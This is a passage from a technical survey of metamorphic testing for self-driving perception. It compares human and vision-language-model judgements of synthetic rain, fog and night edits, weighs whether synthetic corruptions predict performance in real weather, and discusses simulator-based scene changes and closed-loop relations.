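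The jury accepted 93% of real rainy photographs, the same share as for Qwen's synthetic rain. These equal rates don't show that Qwen's rain is as good as real rain, because the real photographs only had to look rainy, while the edited ones also had to preserve the scene. The Advai researchers add that editors may draw heavier, more obvious weather than on a typical rainy day, which would make their pictures easier to accept.

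They also used CLIP's features to measure how far each edited picture was from real bad-weather photographs, and the results sometimes contradicted the jury. The OpenAI editor came closest to the real photographs, although the jury ranked it third. Synthetic night pictures were at least 65 times as far away as real ones, yet the jury accepted 96% of those from the best two editors. The researchers trust the jury more on night scenes because CLIP may respond mainly to overall colour and brightness. This explanation is plausible, but they checked it only by looking at examples.

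When the jury rejected a picture from one of the simple libraries, the reason was nearly always its appearance. For Qwen, two thirds of the rejections were solely because the scene had changed. As editors improve, the judge will mainly need to spot altered content in convincing pictures, and current evidence on that is less encouraging. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark of general image generation, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 between a vision-language model's ratings and people's, about as high as between one person and another. On visual flaws, though, the model's ratings matched people's less closely than people's ratings matched each other's, and they were too lenient about unreadable text, boundary glitches and misaligned layouts.

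People and automatic judges can also rank synthetic images differently. Tijink and colleagues asked 77 people to rank four kinds of synthetic rain, and CascadeRS came first with 2,015 points and Cityscapes-Rain third with 1,604. Gemini 2.5 Flash put Cityscapes-Rain first, with 34 points to CascadeRS's 30. That margin is narrow, but Gemini also tied TPSeNCE, which people ranked second, with the physics-based rain of Halder and colleagues, which people ranked last.

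Narrower questions may help. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes an evaluator that gives a vision-language model a fixed list of possible answers to each question and uses detectors to mark the relevant regions of the picture. A tester could similarly ask whether the traffic light is red in both the source and follow-up images, which is closer to what the metamorphic relation requires than asking whether the picture looks realistic. However, some of the evaluator's checks use only one frame per video, so they cannot detect flicker or a car that slides sideways.

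## Human judgements of validity and realism

Researchers usually judge an automatic validator by how often it agrees with people. Some studies ask people what an image shows. Others also show them the source image and ask whether the altered version still means the same thing, and others ask only whether an image looks real. These questions can have different answers, so the validator's measured agreement depends on which one people were asked.

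### Naming what is in the image

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, which altered images until a classifier got them wrong, and asked people to name what they saw in the results. The tools started from handwritten 5s, photographs of house numbers showing a 5, and pictures of pizza. DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers from which a generative model produces an image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing, bends its lines and converts it back, which doesn't work for pizza. Each tool supplied 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers, and all but DeepJanus also supplied 20 pictures of pizza, for a total of 1,080 images.

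A total of 220 crowd workers took part, and two judged each image. For the digits, they could choose any digit from 0 to 9 or answer that the image did not show one. For pizza, the options were pizza, the class that the classifier had wrongly chosen, another real object, or no real object. An image counted as valid if both workers chose a class from the domain, and as invalid if neither did. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images for which only one did. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their original label.

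| Generator | Handwritten 5 | House number 5 | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Most of the images are valid by this test, but many no longer show what they originally showed. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. Multiplying these figures gives about 114 house-number images that both people accepted and that still showed a 5, out of the 500 that the tools had counted as misclassifications.

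The 50% for DLFuzz is odd, because noise too faint to notice can hardly turn a 5 into another digit. House-number pictures are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so some people probably misread a 5 that was still there. Riccio and Tonella report no ratings of unaltered house numbers, which would have shown how often people misread them. Misreading is unlikely to explain the 9% for Sinvad and DeepJanus, though, since people read the other tools' house numbers as a 5 far more often.

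Discarding the images on which the two people disagreed also inflates some tools' validity scores. The two people agreed on 93 to 99% of the handwritten digits but only 68 to 76% of the house numbers, and the discarded images are presumably the hardest to recognise. For Sinvad's pizzas, they agreed on 10 of 20 images and accepted 6 of those as valid. The reported validity is therefore 60%, although both people accepted only 30% of all the images. The rule is also lenient because two people who read the same image as a 5 and a 6 would count as agreeing that it is valid.

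### Where people and automated validators disagree

The two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, agreed with people on an average of 78% of the images. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with them on about 88%, averaged in the same way, because people accepted most of the images.

People rejected 95 images in all. DAIV also rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29, mostly because both tools rejected almost every house number from DeepJanus. Those images are black and white, unlike the coloured photographs in the training data, but when people agreed on an image, which they did for 76 of them, they accepted 46. Of the 65 images from the other four generators that people rejected, DAIV also rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

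DeepXplore's handwritten digits are the hardest case for the validators. People agreed on 93 of them, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that they rejected, so it matched their judgement about 11% of the time. SelfOracle did little better, at 16%.

Grey backgrounds fairly clearly caused the wrong rejections. Every digit in the training data has a pure black background, but DeepXplore often makes the background grey. The validators reconstruct images with unfamiliar backgrounds poorly, although anyone can still read the digits. DeepXplore also made some images almost completely white or black, which people could not recognise. Riccio and Tonella do not explain why the validators accepted the images that people rejected, but an almost uniform image is probably easy to reconstruct.

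The same could happen with fog. Moderate fog changes the background of the whole frame but leaves the road readable, while extremely dense fog turns everything an even grey. A validator of this kind, trained only on clear weather, might reject the moderate fog, even though it is the more useful test, and accept the dense fog, which is useless. This is only an analogy, because the study includes no driving scenes and each of its three datasets supplied a single starting class. Steering also has no list of classes to choose from, so Riccio and Tonella suggest counting an error above some threshold as a misbehaviour. People would still have to judge whether the correct angle had changed.

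### The same question for newer generators

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about three types of generative model (VAE, GAN and diffusion). They used the same search program for all three, which alters the model's starting numbers until the classifier makes a mistake. The program started with 100 images per model for each of five tasks and dropped those the classifier already got wrong. Two people again judged each result, and 364 people took part in total.

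The table gives results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of images that both people accepted and that kept their label, out of all the misclassifications the program reported.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
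| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

People confirmed only about a third of the reported misclassifications overall. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, which Maryam and colleagues attribute to the low resolution and limited variety of the digit images. They write that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts were 37 and 5, a difference of 32 images and a ratio of about seven.

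The validity percentages behind these counts are not comparable with Riccio and Tonella's because Maryam and colleagues keep split verdicts in the total, so each disagreement lowers the score. No generator exceeds 75% validity on handwritten digits in their study, while every tool exceeds 80% in Riccio and Tonella's. Much of that gap may come from the difference in calculation.

### Comparing two versions of a driving scene

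In driving studies, people usually see both versions of a scene. In the human check of DILLEMA, for example, participants were asked whether important objects were still there. Liang and colleagues asked a broader question about AutoMT, which derives metamorphic relations from traffic rules and edits driving videos to match. Fifteen licensed drivers compared original and follow-up clips and rated how realistic the follow-up was. The question listed picture quality and agreement with the original clip as examples of what to consider.

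Drivers gave 118 follow-up clips a mean rating of 3.61 out of 5, and 64.5% of the clips scored above neutral. All 118 had passed AutoMT's automated checks, which reject more than half of the clips it generates, so the typical unfiltered clip is probably worse. Agreement between drivers was low (κ = 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

The wording of the question may explain some of that disagreement. Anyone who gave a rating below neutral had to explain it, and Liang and colleagues describe three of these complaints:

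- The editor had added pedestrians crossing the road, as instructed, but had also removed some trees, so the scene was no longer the same.
- Another clip showed a pedestrian on a road where, according to the driver, pedestrians rarely appear.
- A clip with an added yellow light was blurry and unnaturally smooth.

These complaints are, in order, about whether the scene was preserved, how likely the event is, and image quality. Only the blur is clearly a defect in realism. Liang and colleagues reply that the missing trees do not affect the test and that an unlikely pedestrian is a legitimate rare case. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a low rating does not show that a test is invalid. A highly rated test may also be invalid, because a driver who likes the picture quality may overlook a change in the road.

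The same drivers judged whether the driving network's predicted speed or steering was reasonable after the change. Their judgements agreed with the metamorphic relation in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Drivers found the prediction reasonable in about a third of the cases that violated the relation. In one of these, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed, which drivers considered safe enough. Drivers were sometimes stricter than the relation, as when AutoMT added a red light and the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but they expected the car to stop.

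Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, asked separate questions about realism and reasonable driving. Their tool, RMT, turns if-then rules written in ordinary English into metamorphic relations and edits photographs accordingly. They recruited 64 crowd workers to rate 345 pairs of images from 1 to 7, with eight assigned to each pair. Images with an added pedestrian or traffic sign averaged about 6 for realism, those with lane lines removed or day turned into night averaged above 5, and those with buildings replaced by trees averaged about 4.7. Agreement was 0.48, higher than for AutoMT's clips on a similar scale, although the two studies used different formulas. Workers were paid 50 cents for a task of about 15 minutes, which gave them little incentive to inspect the images closely.

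The answers about driving are harder to reconcile with the conclusions. For most of the rules, the median rating for predictions that violated the relation was 6 out of 7, so people found them reasonable. Ratings of violations were lower for the rules about trees and night, at about 4 and 5. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people consistently considered the violations to be potential errors. They point out that the sample contained few violations, about 5% of the images for some rules, which is a good reason to draw no firm conclusion either way.

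People may also be unable to make some of these judgements from a still image. For steering, RMT counts a violation when the angle changes by more than 1.39 degrees. An experienced driver looking at a photograph of a road can tell that a sharp left would be wrong, but probably not whether the correct angle is 3 degrees or 5.

### Rating the rain

Tremblay and colleagues asked only about appearance. They showed 67 people 42 images one at a time, six of each of seven kinds, and asked how strongly they agreed that the rain looked realistic. With the answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.77, images from a GAN 0.68, physics-based rain 0.44, and images made with both methods 0.52. Three earlier methods for drawing rain scored between 0.08 and 0.30.

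Viewers judged the GAN images closest to real rain, despite their blur and their reflections of poles that weren't in the scene. In a follow-up survey, 52 of the same people named falling rain and wetness as the main signs of realism in real photographs. The GAN conveyed wetness very well but hardly any falling rain, and the physical model did the opposite. A convincingly wet road apparently matters more to viewers than accurate rain streaks, and adding the streaks to the GAN images lowered their score.

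Including real photographs provides a baseline for the other scores. Deng and colleagues' average of 6 out of 7 for added pedestrians and signs converts to 0.83 on the same scale, higher than real rain scored here. But people were answering a different question about different pictures, and RMT's study had no unaltered photographs to rate on the same scale, so the higher score surely does not mean that pasted-in pedestrians look more real than photographs.

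Tijink and colleagues also included real rain when they tested CascadeRS, which adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks to a photograph using estimated depth and a map of the ground. Their 77 participants rated images from 1 to 5. The published distributions of those ratings can be converted to the same 0-to-1 scale:

| Kind of rain | Tremblay and colleagues | Tijink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
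| Real photographs | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GAN | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| CascadeRS | not tested | 0.65 |
| Cityscapes-Rain | not tested | 0.57 |
| GAN with physics-based rain | 0.52 | not tested |
| Physics-based rain | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The two studies used different people, photographs and GANs, but their results for real, GAN and physics-based rain are very close. This is good evidence that average ratings of a method are repeatable. Individual ratings vary much more. In the later study, 14% of the ratings for real rain were 1 or 2.

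TPSeNCE, the GAN in the later study, had an advantage. It sometimes puts puddles in the wrong place, so Tijink and colleagues generated several images and threw out those with obvious errors. They did not select CascadeRS's images this way. A tester who used every TPSeNCE image would get worse results than those in the table.

People preferred CascadeRS more clearly when they ranked four versions of the same scene. The stated scoring gives 4, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, but the published totals come to exactly 6 points per ranking, which fits 3, 2, 1 and 0. On that reading, CascadeRS averaged 1.87 points and TPSeNCE 1.59, where random ordering would give 1.5, so the preference for CascadeRS is not overwhelming. In a separate ranking of CascadeRS's stages, adding reflections to streaks and fog improved the score more than adding puddles afterwards did, which fits the earlier finding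 about wetness.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking differed from people's, as described above. Tijink and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but a difference in procedure could explain it. People compared the four images side by side, while Gemini was told to act as a visual-effects critic and scored one image at a time from 1 to 10. In the other part of the study, both rated single images from 1 to 5, and their average scores put all five kinds of rain in the same order. Each kind had only eight images, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the conflicting ranking is weak evidence that Gemini judges rain differently from people, because their tasks differed.

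### What people can and cannot judge

People reliably name a clearly visible object. They agreed on the validity of at least 93% of each tool's handwritten digits, and on every pizza image from three of the four tools. With enough raters, they also seem reliable at telling which of two methods makes more realistic rain on average. They are much less reliable when judging a single driving clip, particularly if one question covers several properties.

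Viewers can miss changes in geometry. Those in Tremblay and colleagues' study never saw the clear source images, so they could not have noticed a missing car or a shifted lane marking. They could have noticed a pole's reflection with no pole above it, but they still rated those images highly. Showing viewers both versions helps, as the complaint about missing trees illustrates. None of these studies measured how far the road has to shift before people notice, although a steering relation depends on that threshold.

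Sensor noise is harder for people to judge because they may not see it. People accepted all 99 of the handwritten digits from DLFuzz on which they agreed, and read 99% of them as a 5. The classifier had misread all of them because of noise that people hardly noticed. We can tell from people's answers that the digit is still a 5, but not whether any camera would produce such noise. To find that out, a tester has to compare the noise with recordings from the actual sensor.

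These ratings also can't establish rainfall rate. In Tremblay and colleagues' study, the GAN produced the most realistic-looking rain of the synthetic methods, but nobody could tell whether a given image showed 5 or 50 mm per hour. The visibility of streaks depends heavily on the camera and the background, so the same shower can look heavy in one photograph and be almost invisible in another. If an ODD allows rain up to 10 mm per hour, the tester needs the rate from a rain gauge for real images and from the rendering program for synthetic ones.

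## Whether synthetic weather predicts performance in real weather

A test on synthetic weather has predictive validity if its results predict how the system performs in the real condition. Ratings of realism can't show whether a test has it, because a test may have predictive validity with crude synthetic snow but lack it with convincing snow. Finding out requires running the same networks on synthetic and real bad weather and comparing the results.

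Testers may want to predict a network's score in real fog, its rank among other networks, or whether it will fail on a particular road. A synthetic test can rank networks well and still be useless for predicting individual failures.

### Fifteen corruptions and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes images of streets in ordinary weather. The networks covered 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features), from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). The study applied 15 standard corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, to the Cityscapes validation images. All had severity 3 out of 5, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.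 The same networks then labelled ACDC's images of real fog, night, rain and snow.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between the networks' synthetic and real scores, where 1 means that the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. The last column gives approximate 95% ranges, which assume that the 26 networks are independent. Many of them share a design, so the true uncertainty is larger.

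| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |
| None available | Rain | not tested | |

A network's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for fog, where the synthetic score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the real one, and for night, where it accounts for 7%. There is no evidence either way for rain.

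Resemblance to the real condition does not explain the pattern well. Synthetic snow has the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. The frost corruption, which lays a photograph of frost over the image, predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did, though the ranges overlap and the order could be due to chance. The two weak results, for night and fog, have fairly simple explanations. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it is an odd stand-in for night. The synthetic fog does not vary with distance, so its failure is little evidence about fog computed from depth.

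*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) comes from the same group and repeats the comparison in an appendix, with the same pattern, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It adds a much larger benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Models that scored better on clean images also tended to score better on their worst corruption. Clean scores on Cityscapes agreed closely with those on ADE20K, a collection of general scenes, but worst-corruption scores agreed only weakly. A ranking of models under corruption may therefore not hold even for other photographs with the same corruptions.

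The detectors performed reasonably well under most corruptions but failed almost completely under depth-based synthetic fog. Without a comparison with real fog, it is unclear whether this fog exposed a weakness that fog that ignores depth does not, or was too dense.

### Better networks and different cameras

If better networks are better everywhere, almost any hard test will correlate with any other. Partial correlation can remove this effect. Write *s* for the scores in synthetic weather, *r* for those in real weather and *c* for those on clear pictures. The correlation between *s* and *r* that remains after allowing for *c* is

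$$\rho_{sr\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{sr} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{rc}^2)}}.$$

If clear-weather scores correlate at 0.85 with both synthetic-weather and real-weather scores, controlling for them reduces the correlation between synthetic and real scores from 0.759 to 0.13. The synthetic test then adds almost no information beyond the clear-weather score. If they correlate at only 0.7 with both, the correlation falls to 0.53, and the synthetic test is still useful. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report this calculation.

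*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared image classifiers by effective robustness, or how far their accuracy under changed conditions exceeds what their ordinary accuracy predicts. Some synthetic changes predicted the effects of natural ones better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural changes. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others, so a plain average over a standard set is probably not the best predictor of robustness to natural changes.

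Metamorphic relations concern changes in output, so correlating the networks' drops in score would be closer to what a tester needs than correlating the scores themselves. Each network would have two drops, one from clear weather to synthetic fog and one from clear weather to real fog, and the correlation would be between these two drops across networks.

*A Study on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) points out that ACDC differs from Cityscapes in place and camera as well as weather. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded ACDC in Switzerland with a GoPro. In their tests, DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 62.5% on ACDC's clear pictures after training on clear ACDC pictures, but only 51.7% after training on Cityscapes. The new camera and place therefore lowered its score by about 11 points. Bad weather lowered the Cityscapes-trained version's score by another 14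 points, to 38.0%. For the newer SegFormer, the corresponding drops were 4 and 12 points. Part of the correlation with ACDC may thus reflect how well each network handles an unfamiliar camera.

Comparing bad-weather ACDC with clear ACDC removes most, but not all, of this problem. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The standard score also counts regions that annotators could label only with outside help, and a valid relation should not require a network to recognise these. Testers can exclude them using the masks included in ACDC.

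The ranking also depends on training. Sakaridis and colleagues found that networks trained on ACDC's bad-weather images ranked quite differently from networks trained only on normal conditions. A synthetic test that correctly ranks networks trained on normal conditions may therefore be of little use for judging a commercial system whose developers have already collected real fog and snow data.

### Clear2Fog, human preference and detection

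Mohamed and Huang asked 22 people to compare 20 pairs of foggy pictures. Each pair showed the same scene at matching visibility, from 20 to 80 m, with one picture from their depth-based fog program, Clear2Fog, and the other from Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic set. People found the Clear2Fog picture more realistic in 409 of 440 judgements (93%).

Mohamed and Huang also tested whether detectors benefited. They trained a detector on each kind of synthetic fog, trained it further on real foggy photographs from the Seeing Through Fog collection, and tested it on other photographs from that collection. The scores below are mean average precision, the usual measure of detection performance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

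| Synthetic fog used first | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| None | 0.255 |
| Clear2Fog, 50 m visibility | 0.259 |
| Clear2Fog, 20 to 80 m visibility | 0.272 |
| Multifog KITTI, with new depth estimates | 0.279 |

The fog that people liked less had the highest average, but the last two results overlap given the variation between training runs. Mohamed and Huang infer that fog that looks more realistic to people need not be more useful for detectors. This is plausible, but the two comparisons used different pictures. People saw the original Multifog KITTI, and their preference for Clear2Fog was clearest in the sky and the distance, where depth errors show most. For the detection test, Mohamed and Huang remade the Multifog KITTI fog with Clear2Fog's depth network, so that the two methods differed only in the airlight. Nobody has tested whether the depth errors, which people may have disliked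 most, also affect a detector's performance.

A larger experiment by Mohamed and Huang comes closer to testing predictive validity. They used 270,000 driving images to train separate detectors on clear weather, fog with 150 m visibility, and a mixture of fogs with visibility from 50 to 300 m. In synthetic fog, both fog-trained detectors beat the one trained on clear images. On 1,140 real foggy photographs, however, the clear-weather detector scored highest at 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained at 150 m and 0.059 for the one trained on the mixture.

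The gaps are small, though larger than the variation between runs. All three detectors also scored so low that the unfamiliar camera and places probably mattered more than the fog. Training on roughly 800 of the real photographs gave a score of 0.255 on the test portion. Still, anyone choosing among these three detectors by their results on synthetic fog would have picked the wrong one.

Mohamed and Huang got mixed results when they trained on the large synthetic fog set first and the real one afterwards. With the default learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), the two versions of Clear2Fog scored 0.245 and 0.249, below the 0.255 from real fog alone. At ten times that rate, they scored 0.257 and 0.261. The largest gain in the paper, 0.0117, came from Multifog KITTI. Mohamed and Huang compared every learning rate against the same real-only score, so a higher rate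 might have improved the baseline too.

### Conflicting results

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports a better result for synthetic fog. A network trained on ACDC's clear pictures plus synthetic fog scored 46.45 on ACDC's real fog, while one trained on the clear pictures plus real fog scored 44.60. The result probably differs from Clear2Fog's partly because the clear training pictures came from the same collection as the test pictures, so the network had already trained on images from that camera. Training on real snow and rain improved performance in fog more than training on real fog did, which again suggests that general robustness accounts for much of the benefit.

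However, synthetic weather that improves training does not necessarily predict performance in real weather. Training on synthetic fog may make a network less sensitive to low contrast, even if tests with that fog poorly predict which real images the network will get wrong.

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, compared programs that remove fog before a detector sees the picture. They kept the detector fixed and used Foggy Cityscapes for synthetic fog and ACDC for real fog. These are some of the detection scores:

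| Treatment of the foggy picture | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| DehazeFormer, trained on Foggy Cityscapes | 25.57% | 35.63% |
| CLAHE, a simple contrast filter | 23.83% | 37.73% |
| DehazeFormer, trained on other data | 23.79% | 38.04% |
| No treatment | 22.95% | 37.32% |
| MITNet | 22.51% | 28.32% |

The option that scored best in synthetic fog almost matched the detector's 25.60% on the clear pictures, but in real fog it was worse than doing nothing. Across the ten single-step options with scores on both sets, the two rankings still have a correlation of about 0.66, mainly because the worst options were bad on both. Two rankings can therefore correlate fairly well even when the top choice is wrong, and the top choice is usually the one that matters.

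Aryashad and colleagues suggest that the winner had overfitted to "depth-independent noise patterns", but this can't be quite right because Foggy Cityscapes computes its fog from depth. Their other suggestion, that real fog is less uniform, is more plausible. The detector also scored higher in ACDC's real fog than on clear Cityscapes images, which shows that the two datasets differ considerably in ways other than weather. A score in synthetic fog on one dataset does not predict the score in real fog on another.

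### From a ranking to a single failure

Suppose a tester has 100 clear pictures, adds fog to each, and also has a real foggy picture of every scene with the same visibility. Networks A and B give these results:

| Network | Fails in synthetic fog | Fails in real fog | Fails in both on the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 scenes | 10 scenes | 1 scene |
| B | 30 scenes | 30 scenes | 9 scenes |

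The synthetic test ranks the networks correctly and matches their failure rates in real fog exactly. But only one of A's ten synthetic failures recurs in real fog, as expected by chance, because A fails on a tenth of all real foggy scenes. A developer who investigated the ten reports would learn nothing about which real scenes make A fail. For example, A might fail in synthetic fog where bad depth estimates leave a clear rim around a car, but in real fog where the road is wet.

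The correlation studies average over hundreds of pictures per network, so they cannot distinguish this case from one in which all ten failures recur. To confirm single failures, a tester needs to know

$$\Pr(\text{failure in real fog} \mid \text{failure in synthetic fog})$$

for the same scene, and to compare it with the overall failure rate in real fog. If six of A's ten failures recurred, a scene that failed in synthetic fog would be six times as likely as an average scene to fail in real fog. Then a violation would be worth investigating even before anyone had photographed that road in fog.

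Testing whether synthetic weather predicts performance in real weather takes paired recordings of the same place in clear and bad weather. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice and matched the frames by GPS position. But traffic changes between drives, and the car may take a slightly different line, so the correct steering angle may differ too. *WeatherProof* (2023) offers closer pairs, 147,800 for training and 26,200 for testing, in which both images have the same segmentation labels. A follow-up paper, also called *WeatherProof* (2024), criticises ACDC because the underlying scene differs between its paired images. WeatherProof's images come from stationary cameras, so they can test segmentation but not steering.

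A tester could take the clear picture from each pair, add synthetic weather as strong as the weather in the real one, and run the network on the clear, synthetic and real versions. None of the studies above does this. Matching the strength is the hard part because, as Panwar and colleagues point out, testers can record the severity of real fog but not choose it. If a network fails in synthetic fog with 100 m visibility but succeeds at the same place in real fog with 300 m visibility, the success doesn't show that it would also succeed in real fog with 100 m visibility.

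*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, offers a partial solution for rain and snow. It selects image statistics that distinguish real bad weather from clear conditions, and requires their values at every synthetic severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This keeps the synthetic weather from being far stronger than real weather, but matching two statistics doesn't guarantee that it hides the same objects real weather would.

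*CrowdCC* also keeps corruptions that rank the models in nearly the same order, because similar rankings do not imply the same cause of failure. Likewise, a network that fails on the same scene in both synthetic and real fog may fail for different reasons. It may have missed the lane markings in one image and misclassified a patch of glare as a vehicle in the other. In that case, a repair based on the synthetic image would not fix the real failure.

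## Changing the scene in a simulator instead of editing the image

A program that edits a finished picture has to guess what the camera would have recorded, because the picture contains only one view of the street. If *x* is the source image, the program computes

$$x' = \mathrm{edit}(x).$$

A simulator stores the street itself. Its scene *s* lists the roads, buildings, vehicles and lamps with their shapes and positions, and a renderer calculates the images from that list. In a scene-level transformation, the tester changes the scene and renders it again:

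$$x = \mathrm{render}(s), \qquad x' = \mathrm{render}(\mathrm{change}(s)).$$

### Adding a parked car

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 36 km/h, and a small child stands 30 m ahead and 3.6 m to the right of its camera. The tester parks another car between them. The parked car is 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. Its rear is 20 m ahead of the camera, and its left side is 2 m to the right.

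The parked car hides the child, except perhaps through its windows, until the self-driving car has travelled 17.6 m. The child is then 12.4 m ahead, so the system has 1.2 seconds instead of 3 before the car is level with the child. If the sun is on the right, 30 degrees above the horizon, the parked car casts a shadow 2.6 m long, which reaches past the middle of the lane. A wet road reflects the parked car if the renderer calculates reflections. Lidar pulses that would have reached the child bounce off the parked car and return sooner. At 20 frames per second, the parked car is half a metre closer in each new frame, and it keeps its shape and colour.

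A simulator generates all of these effects from the same scene, so they are consistent with each other, whereas an image editor would have to get each one right separately, in every frame and for both sensors.

The simulator also records the true position, size and class of every object, so nobody has to label the follow-up images. Its list of objects includes the child even while no camera could see them, so a relation for a detector must exclude hidden objects. The true state also doesn't determine how the car should drive. Many drivers slow down or move slightly to the left when they pass a parked car, so a relation that allowed no change in speed or steering would be wrong here, even with flawless images.

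### Relations over whole drives

In DeepTest and DeepRoad, the network steers through a recording. If it turns the wheel too far, the next frame looks the same as if it had steered perfectly. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions alter what it sees next:

$$x_t = \mathrm{render}(s_t), \qquad a_t = D(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the system's command at time *t* and *F* is the simulator's model of how vehicles and traffic move. A steering error may now grow until the car leaves the road, or the system may correct it a moment later. The tester changes the scene at the start and compares two whole drives.

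Comparing the two drives frame by frame doesn't work. Suppose a system sensibly drives at 8 m/s in fog instead of 10 m/s. After ten seconds the car is 20 m behind where it was in the clear-weather drive. If the road bends there, the two steering angles may differ by several degrees, even though the car steers identically at every point of the road. The tester can instead compare the drives at the same places, or compare a summary such as the greatest distance from the centre of the lane. Even then, the slower car may reach a traffic light after it has turned red, so it should stop there in fog but not in clear weather.

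Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, handle the timing problem with dynamic time warping. This method matches moments of one drive with moments of the other, keeps them in order, and picks the matching with the smallest total squared difference. A limit on how far moments may shift rules out absurd matches. Only moments in a critical interval count, such as the time when a pedestrian is close enough for the car to need to slow down. The size of the violation is an average over the matched pairs *T*:

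$$E = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(t_s,\,t_q)\in T} \mathrm{diff}(t_s, t_q).$$

Here $t_s$ and $t_q$ are the speeds or steering angles in the source and follow-up drives. For steering, diff is $|t_q - t_s|$ minus one degree. For relations that require the car to slow down by 20%, diff is $t_q - 0.8\,t_s$. A positive *E* means the relation is violated.

The system under test was InterFuser, which combines lidar with several cameras, in the CARLA simulator. The 13 relations came from earlier studies and fall into three groups:

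| Change to the scene | Required output | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside, pedestrian or vehicle ahead, night, rain | at least 20% slower | 3.8 per search on average |
| Denser fog, sun to rain | steering within 1 degree | none |
| Different size, speed or position of the car or an obstacle, extra road users | steering within 1 degree | similar to the first group |

CoCoMEGA evolves one small population of source scenes and another of changes, and breeds new ones from those that produce the largest violations. If two objects overlap, the simulator may fail to run the scene, in which case the tool discards that combination of scene and change as invalid. Each simulation takes about two minutes, and each search was limited to 200 simulations. The figure of 3.8 counts only fairly severe violations that differ clearly from one another. Random search found 2.1 by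 the same standard. These numbers are far smaller than DeepRoad's thousands, partly because DeepRoad counted every frame.

Experts confirmed most of the violations as real safety risks, so the rest were presumably false reports. Some of the relations can lead to false reports. One requires the steering to stay the same when an obstacle grows, but a car may have to swerve further round a larger obstacle. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses similar relations in CARLA and ensures that each source scene meets the relation's precondition, for example that the car has detected an obstacle and is trying to avoid it. This is good practice, but it does not fix a relation that requires the wrong output.

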